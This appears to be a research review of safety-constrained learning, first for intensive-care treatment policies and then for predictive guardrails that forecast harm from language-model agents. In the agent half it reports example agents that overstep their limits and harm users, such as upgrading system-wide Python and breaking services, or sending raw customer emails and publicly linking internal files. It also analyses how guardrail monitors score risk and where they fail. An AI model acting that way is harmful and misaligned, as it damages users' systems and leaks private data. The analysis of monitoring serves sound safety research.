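The focus on worst outcomes probably explains little of the better separation. With a single undiscounted signal, a patient's outcome can only be death or recovery. If the risk of death is *p*, the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is 10*p*, up to a maximum of 1. A 3% risk becomes 30% and a 5% risk becomes 50%, but the order of the patients stays the same. The change in how the networks learned is a more likely explanation. Adding the penalty alone raised the score to 0.77, and so did estimating the distribution alone.

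The data came from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, so the study doesn't show whether the method works elsewhere.

### Guarded learning from records

The methods above learn only from the final outcome. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) instead rewards a policy every four hours for a low organ-failure score and leaves death out of the training objective. The policy must also limit how often oxygen saturation falls below 92% and urine output falls below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

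A *guardian* adds a further constraint. It records a cost $g_h$ of 1 whenever the patient's state and treatment at step *h* are unlike those in the records, where predictions are unreliable. The researchers want the probability of any such departure within *H* steps to be at most β. They replace this requirement with a discounted one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}g_h\Big]\le\beta .$$

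The proof starts from the fact that the probability of at least one departure can't exceed the expected number of departures. The discounted sum gives departures within *H* steps less weight than the finite count does, but it also includes later departures. If these make up for the lost weight, the discounted limit is stricter. The proof therefore needs a high γ and a short *H*.

The proof assumes that later departures occur. Suppose a policy has a 6% chance of departing at step 20 and never departs otherwise. With γ = 0.99, its discounted cost is 0.049, so it satisfies a limit of β = 0.05 even though its risk is 0.06. Raising γ reduces how far the risk can exceed the limit but doesn't eliminate the excess. A stricter limit of βγ^*H*, or 0.041 in this case, would eliminate it without any assumption about later departures.

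The learned patient model also differs from real patients. The researchers suggest a modest *H*, so that model errors have less time to grow, and a γ close to 1, so that later costs count for more. They describe this part of the argument as "heuristic". Even a complete proof would only limit how far treatment departs from what the data cover, and would not limit deaths.

They tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Estimated mortality with the method was 1.38%, which is 78% lower than the 6.32% under standard care. Low-oxygen states fell by about 50% and low-urine states by about 20%. Algorithms that learned without a model of the patient also reduced low-oxygen states but made low urine output more common. The researchers suggest that oxygen responds quickly to treatment, while urine output depends on the delayed effects of fluids.

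The mortality figure comes from simulated patients. At each step, the simulator predicts what happens next from similar cases in the records. The researchers trained the policy in a simulator of the same kind, so the policy could score well in both by exploiting errors they share. The simulation also stops after a fixed number of steps, so it misses later deaths. The result is a reason to study the policy further, but it doesn't show that the policy would save four in five of the patients who now die.

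### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

Doctors give the strongest treatments to the patients most likely to die. Statisticians call this *confounding by indication*. For example, suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 5% to 4% in mild ones. Half of the patients are severe cases, and doctors give the drug to 90% of them but only 10% of the mild ones. Then 36% of treated patients die, compared with 9.5% of untreated patients, even though the drug lowers the risk of death in both groups.

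A different horizon or discount factor would not correct this. A critic can compare similar patients only if the state records how ill each one was, and doctors may act on signs that never reach the database. *medR* (2026) argues similarly against learning from death alone, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best care. In its tests on sepsis and ventilation, a policy that learned only from mortality had the lowest return. The researchers therefore reward signs that the patient is stabilising and use mortality only to judge the reward.

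More frequent rewards shorten the delay, but they can favour a treatment that helps now and harms later. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used hourly records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Patients whose doctors' doses were closer to those of the pain-only policy died slightly more often (a correlation of 0.12). Patients whose doses were closer to those of the policy that also counted deaths died less often (−0.32).

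The pain-only policy gave more opioids to patients with many other illnesses, while the other policy gave them fewer. The pain-only policy may therefore be dangerous, but it also tended to copy the doses that doctors give to such patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Romero-Hernández and Camara say their results show associations, not causes.

### Deaths after the record ends

Both dead-end studies count a death only if it comes within 48 hours of the last observation. A patient who dies a week later counts as a survivor. The records span at most 72 hours, so the estimate covers about five days and is in effect a finite-horizon estimate, even though γ is 1.

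Romero-Hernández and Camara extend the period to 30 days after discharge and record any death in that period as a cost in the last hour of the stay. With their γ of 0.99 and hourly steps, a death 30 days after discharge would otherwise lose more than 99.9% of its weight. Their method still discounts the cost over the time between a dose and discharge, so a death has only 9% of its full weight for a dose given ten days before discharge.

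### Treatments that doctors rarely try

Records also contain little information about the effects of rarely used treatments. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from MIMIC-III. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but only about one in eight state-treatment combinations appears often enough in the records to estimate its effects. For the rest, the simulator assumes by default that the treatment works like the average of the common ones in the same state. It can also be set to assume that the treatment kills the patient.

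This choice can determine the result. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78% under the first assumption and 0.8% under the second. For the doctors' own policy, the rates are 78% and 42%. The simulator doesn't discount, so these gaps come entirely from missing data. Alif and colleagues prove that the gap can't exceed the probability that the policy ever uses a rare treatment. When at least one of the policies being compared might use a rare treatment, the records alone are enough to settle only 6.6% of comparisons. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than common ones raises the share to 46%.

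A policy that uses only common treatments has the same survival rate however we fill the gaps. This is a good reason to keep a policy close to the records, as the guardian does. But following such a policy can't show us that a rarely used treatment would save more lives. We would need new evidence for that, such as a clinical trial.

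## Language-model agents: forecasting harm several actions ahead

A language-model agent that writes files, sends emails and installs software has far more options than a doctor choosing a dose, so past records may not contain the exact action it proposes. Some designers therefore use a model to forecast the action's consequences before the agent takes it.

### A harmless step and a late failure

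*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a Python project running on a user's computer. The project needed a different version of Python. The agent could have installed that version in a separate environment, but it upgraded the system-wide version instead. The project then ran, but the computer's package manager and important services depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the system.

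The upgrade resembles the quick repair, because the agent's last good chance to prevent the harm is the action that causes it. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a different office task that leaves more time. An agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It reads customers' emails, saves them to a working file and sends the team a message that includes the raw data. The last chance to prevent the harm comes just before the agent sends the message. A check at that point needs no forecast, but it must account for what the agent put in the file.

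A *guardrail* checks an agent's proposed actions, much as a shield does. A reactive guardrail checks only whether an action looks safe now, so it would probably approve the Python upgrade. A *predictive guardrail* also predicts what the action may lead to.

### Forecasts in words

Chen and colleagues' guardrail gives a language model the task, the current screen, the proposed action, up to seven past steps and a list of safety policies. The model predicts how the screen will change, then describes the action's long-term effect, such as whether it helps the task or does something hard to undo. It then lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts this list into a severity score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action.

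The long-term forecast covers no stated number of steps, and the score includes no discount factor. The score is also uncalibrated, so a designer can use it to rank actions but can't compare it with a limit on risk. In one published example, an action that violates two policies scores 0.8, which doesn't mean that harm follows 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues avoided simulating a long series of screens because errors would build up from one to the next.

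They tested the guardrail on 44 computer tasks with long-term risks, using an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without a guardrail, the agent complied with the policies in all but three of the tasks (93.2%). With the guardrail it complied in all 44, but removing the long-term forecast lowered compliance to about 93% again. With a general safety prompt instead, the agent also complied in every task but completed only one. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for the guardrail, which appears to be for a larger set of 100 tasks. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with the guardrail and ten without it. The forecast may well have helped, but three violations are too few to show by how much.

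In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to forecast. In their example, an agent sets up a lighting tool that works with one version of a graphics driver. It later plans to install a newer driver for another task, which would break the tool. A guardrail that sees only the last few steps could miss the conflict.

The training data come from simulated agent runs, each split at important decisions. The model reads the first part of a run, writes a summary of what will happen next and labels the situation safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. Half of the reward for a summary depends on how well it matches the actual continuation, and half on whether it leads to the correct label. The output is a category with no stated horizon or probability.

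On a benchmark of long computer tasks, 84.2% of cases ended unsafely without a guardrail and 7.5% with one. The latter figure rose to 16.3% when the model had to judge without first writing a forecast. When the model received a summary of what actually happened next, 5.3% of cases still ended unsafely, so better forecasts alone would not have prevented every failure. Early warning was much harder, with 49.8% of cases ending unsafely when the guardrail had access to only the first quarter of each run.

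### Probabilities from a simplified agent

Other guardrails calculate a probability. Dhodapkar and Pishori reduce an agent's history to the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into five risk levels, the highest of which is a violation. The researchers count how often agents move from one level to another and put the resulting probabilities in a matrix *P*. The probability of a violation within *h* steps from level *i* is then

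$$\big[P^{h}\big]_{i,\text{violated}} .$$

The paper uses a finite-horizon risk because its model gives every state a lifetime risk of 1. This happens because the model has no state for a task that ends safely, so a simulated agent keeps working until it commits a violation. The paper concludes that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety, but in the actual data, 186 of 357 runs (52%) contained a violation. Adding a safe final state would make lifetime risk informative.

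The five-step risk depends strongly on the task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the risk is below 5% from any level. A monitor based on these figures detected 36 of 38 violations in the test runs, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. The labelling system uses the kind of tool and the sensitivity of the files, and can't check whether an email's text is harmless. It counted all 100 communication runs as violations, perhaps including some in which the agent had removed the private details.

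*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) estimates the probability that an agent will never reach an unsafe state. One minus this probability is the undiscounted lifetime risk. The method also allows a finite horizon. In the paper's example, a household agent puts water on to boil and then leaves the kitchen for another errand, under a rule that it must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The model's state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the ten minutes have passed. If the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the designer requires 0.9, the agent gets a warning and can turn off the stove before it leaves.

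In tests on simulated household tasks with a small 2024 model, warnings at the 0.9 threshold reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 14.1%, but also reduced task completion from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent, rather than warning it, reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%.

The accuracy of the output probability is uncertain. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs, but they calculated that the household tasks would need at least 530 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Even that error is too large for a limit of 0.05. In their tests on simulated cars, requiring a safety probability of 0.5 caused false alarms in 75% of safe runs. They avoided false alarms by requiring only 0.3, which accepts an estimated violation risk of up to 70%. This suggests that the risk estimates were too high, at least for those runs. Wang and colleagues also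 warn that a state with too little detail can omit delayed effects, as when a machine's state doesn't record which repair it had.

### A discount and a cut-off in one score

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores. One estimates whether the proposed action is itself hazardous, and the other whether the run is heading towards a hazard. Its example of the second case is an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it.

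For a state *d* steps before the first hazardous action, the training target for the second score is

$$y=\begin{cases}e^{-(d-1)/1.5} & \text{if } 1\le d\le 3,\\ 0 & \text{if } d>3.\end{cases}$$

The target is therefore 1 at one step before the hazard, 0.51 at two steps, 0.26 at three steps and 0 any earlier. It combines a steep discount with a three-step cut-off. The ideal prediction is about 0.05 for a hazard with a 20% chance of occurring exactly three steps later, but 0 for a hazard that is certain to occur four steps later.

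At this stage, a perfectly trained score would be a discounted cost over a short window, but the guardrail then averages recent scores and combines them with the immediate-hazard score, using weights chosen on separate data. Lin and colleagues set the alarm threshold from the highest combined score in each of a set of safe runs. With 99 safe runs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold would be the 90th-lowest of these scores. They call the threshold calibrated, which is true for false alarms, but the combined score is not a calibrated estimate of harm because a designer can't tell from it how often a violation would follow an alarm.

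On test runs from Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, the guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. Some warnings must have come more than three steps ahead, where the training target was 0. The guardrail may have learned to recognise risky kinds of task, which would help on similar tasks but would not be forecasting a particular event. On a benchmark with mostly immediate hazards, it intervened early in 34.8% of unsafe runs. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds because the guardrail tracks the run with a small network instead of prompting a language model to reason about it.

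### Testing the forecasts themselves

A guardrail can make an agent safer without forecasting well, for instance by blocking anything unusual. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested the forecasts separately from their effect on the agent. The tests used seven prediction models, with recorded runs from two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office work with rules on permissions and private information, and IS-Bench contains household tasks.

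Each model received the recording of a run up to a certain point, along with the next proposed action. It then predicted whether a particular action in the recording would be risky and which rules that action would break. The target was either the proposed action or a later one, up to five actions after it in the office tasks and up to two in the household tasks.

Each forecast covers a single action, so it isn't an estimate of finite-horizon risk. In the researchers' example, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version with personal details and acknowledges that it has finished. The correct labels for these four actions are safe, safe, risky and safe. A forecast for the fourth action should be "safe" even though the third action caused a violation.

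Even accurate probabilities for single actions would not determine the risk over a window. If $p_k$ is the probability that action *k* is a violation, the probability of at least one violation in *H* actions satisfies

$$\max_k p_k\ \le\ R_H\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{H}p_k .$$

If six actions each carry a 5% risk, the total risk can range from 5%, when the same runs go wrong every time, to 30%, when different runs go wrong at each action. The expected discounted cost over the six actions has only one possible value, because expected costs add up. The models in this study gave yes-or-no answers, so neither estimate can be calculated from them.

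Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions after the first one, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Overall accuracy can hide such a decline when most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A model that detects 40 of them and raises 20 false alarms is 97% accurate. A model that detects only 10 and raises no false alarms is still 96% accurate, although it misses 40 risky actions.

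Not every model showed this decline. Qwen-AgentWorld kept a fairly steady detection rate when it judged the later action directly, and some models did better at the third household action than at the second. Predicting each intermediate step first was not consistently better than judging the later action directly. Zhao and colleagues show most of these results as curves, so the size of the decline is hard to state precisely.

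The test also combines two tasks, since judging the fifth action requires a model to predict both the agent's choices and their results. A risky fifth action may have nothing to do with the first one. The results are therefore good evidence that models struggle to forecast an agent's later violations, but weaker evidence about whether they can trace the delayed effects of one action.

### Effects on safety, completion and cost

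Zhao and colleagues also ran four agents without forecasts, with forecasts on request, and with a mandatory check that could block an action. The checks covered the next change and summarised possible later risks. The table compares the runs without forecasts to those with mandatory checks. The office figures are scores out of 100, and the household figures are percentages of runs.

| Agent's model | Office safety | Office completion | Household success with confirmed safety | Household success |
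|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 | 77.6 → 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 | 96.2 → 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 | 98.7 → 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 | 97.5 → 94.0 |

Mandatory checks made all four agents safer in the office tasks, though two of them completed clearly less work. Only the Gemini agent safely completed more of the household tasks. Optional forecasts raised the office safety score for two agents and lowered it for the other two.

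The GPT-5.6-Terra agent never requested a forecast in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success was 22.0% when it could request one and 27.5% when it could not. Small differences in the household results therefore mean little, because chance or the mere presence of the tool can change the rate by several points.

With mandatory checks, an average office task used about 850,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes), 6.3 times as many as without forecasts. A household task used about 141,000, or 3.2 times as many.

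In another experiment, the researchers ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, instead of forecasting its outcome, and checked the result against the safety rules. With the Qwen agent in the office tasks, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with forecasts, and later violations still occurred. A sandbox that runs one action is like a one-step look-ahead with a perfect model. It would show that the Python upgrade succeeds, but not that a service fails when it next restarts.

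A high safety score can also be misleading, because an agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule. When the researchers reversed the forecasts, so that the check tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, the Qwen agent's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7.

### Choosing an estimate for an agent

If a forecast leaves out a violation, that violation adds 0 to the estimated cost, whatever the discount factor. Suppose γ = 0.99, so violations 50 actions away keep 61% of their weight, and the model predicts one in five of them. The estimate then includes, on average, 12% of their undiscounted cost. Removing the discount would raise this to 20%, while keeping the discount and predicting all of the violations would raise it to 61%. For runs of this length, better forecasts would help more than a higher γ. A cut-off after three or six actions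 would exclude these violations even if the model could predict them.

When a task has a clear end, the most useful estimate is probably the undiscounted chance of a violation before that end, as in the hospital studies. However, the broken service or the stolen password may be discovered only after the agent has finished. The designer then has to extend the window beyond the task, where forecasts are likely to be even less reliable.

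Making actions easier to undo reduces the need for a long forecast. If the agent saves a copy of the system before the Python upgrade, the user can restore it when the first service fails. Lasting damage can then still be prevented after the upgrade, so a guardrail that detects the failure promptly may be enough. This doesn't work for a leaked file, because nobody can take it back.

### Benchmarks of delayed harm

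Chen and colleagues write that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harm. Their own long-term tasks have the same limitation. They include actions that could cause harm later, such as storing a password in plain text, but the judge assesses the agent's behaviour during the task, and no run continues until someone finds the password.

Later benchmarks fill part of this gap. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces ATBench-Pro, a set of 1,000 agent runs with an average of 49 tool calls each. The earlier benchmarks in its comparison average between one and seven. Some of the violations depend on events far apart in the run, as when an agent grants temporary access and never revokes it. But the tested models judge whether a run was safe after reading all of it. They have to connect an early action with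 a later violation, which is easier than predicting the violation.

*SEAM* (2026) tests computer-using agents on everyday hazards such as allergies and drug interactions. Each hazard becomes apparent only when the agent combines two facts that are harmless separately. An agent also needs to connect information from different places to foresee delayed harm, but the distance between the facts is not a delay between an action and its consequence.

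A benchmark that measures forecasting at different delays would have to label both the action that caused the harm and the step at which the harm occurred. Even one of these labels can be hard to assign. Lin and colleagues had two people independently mark the first hazardous action in runs from three benchmarks, and they chose the same step in only 80% to 88% of cases.
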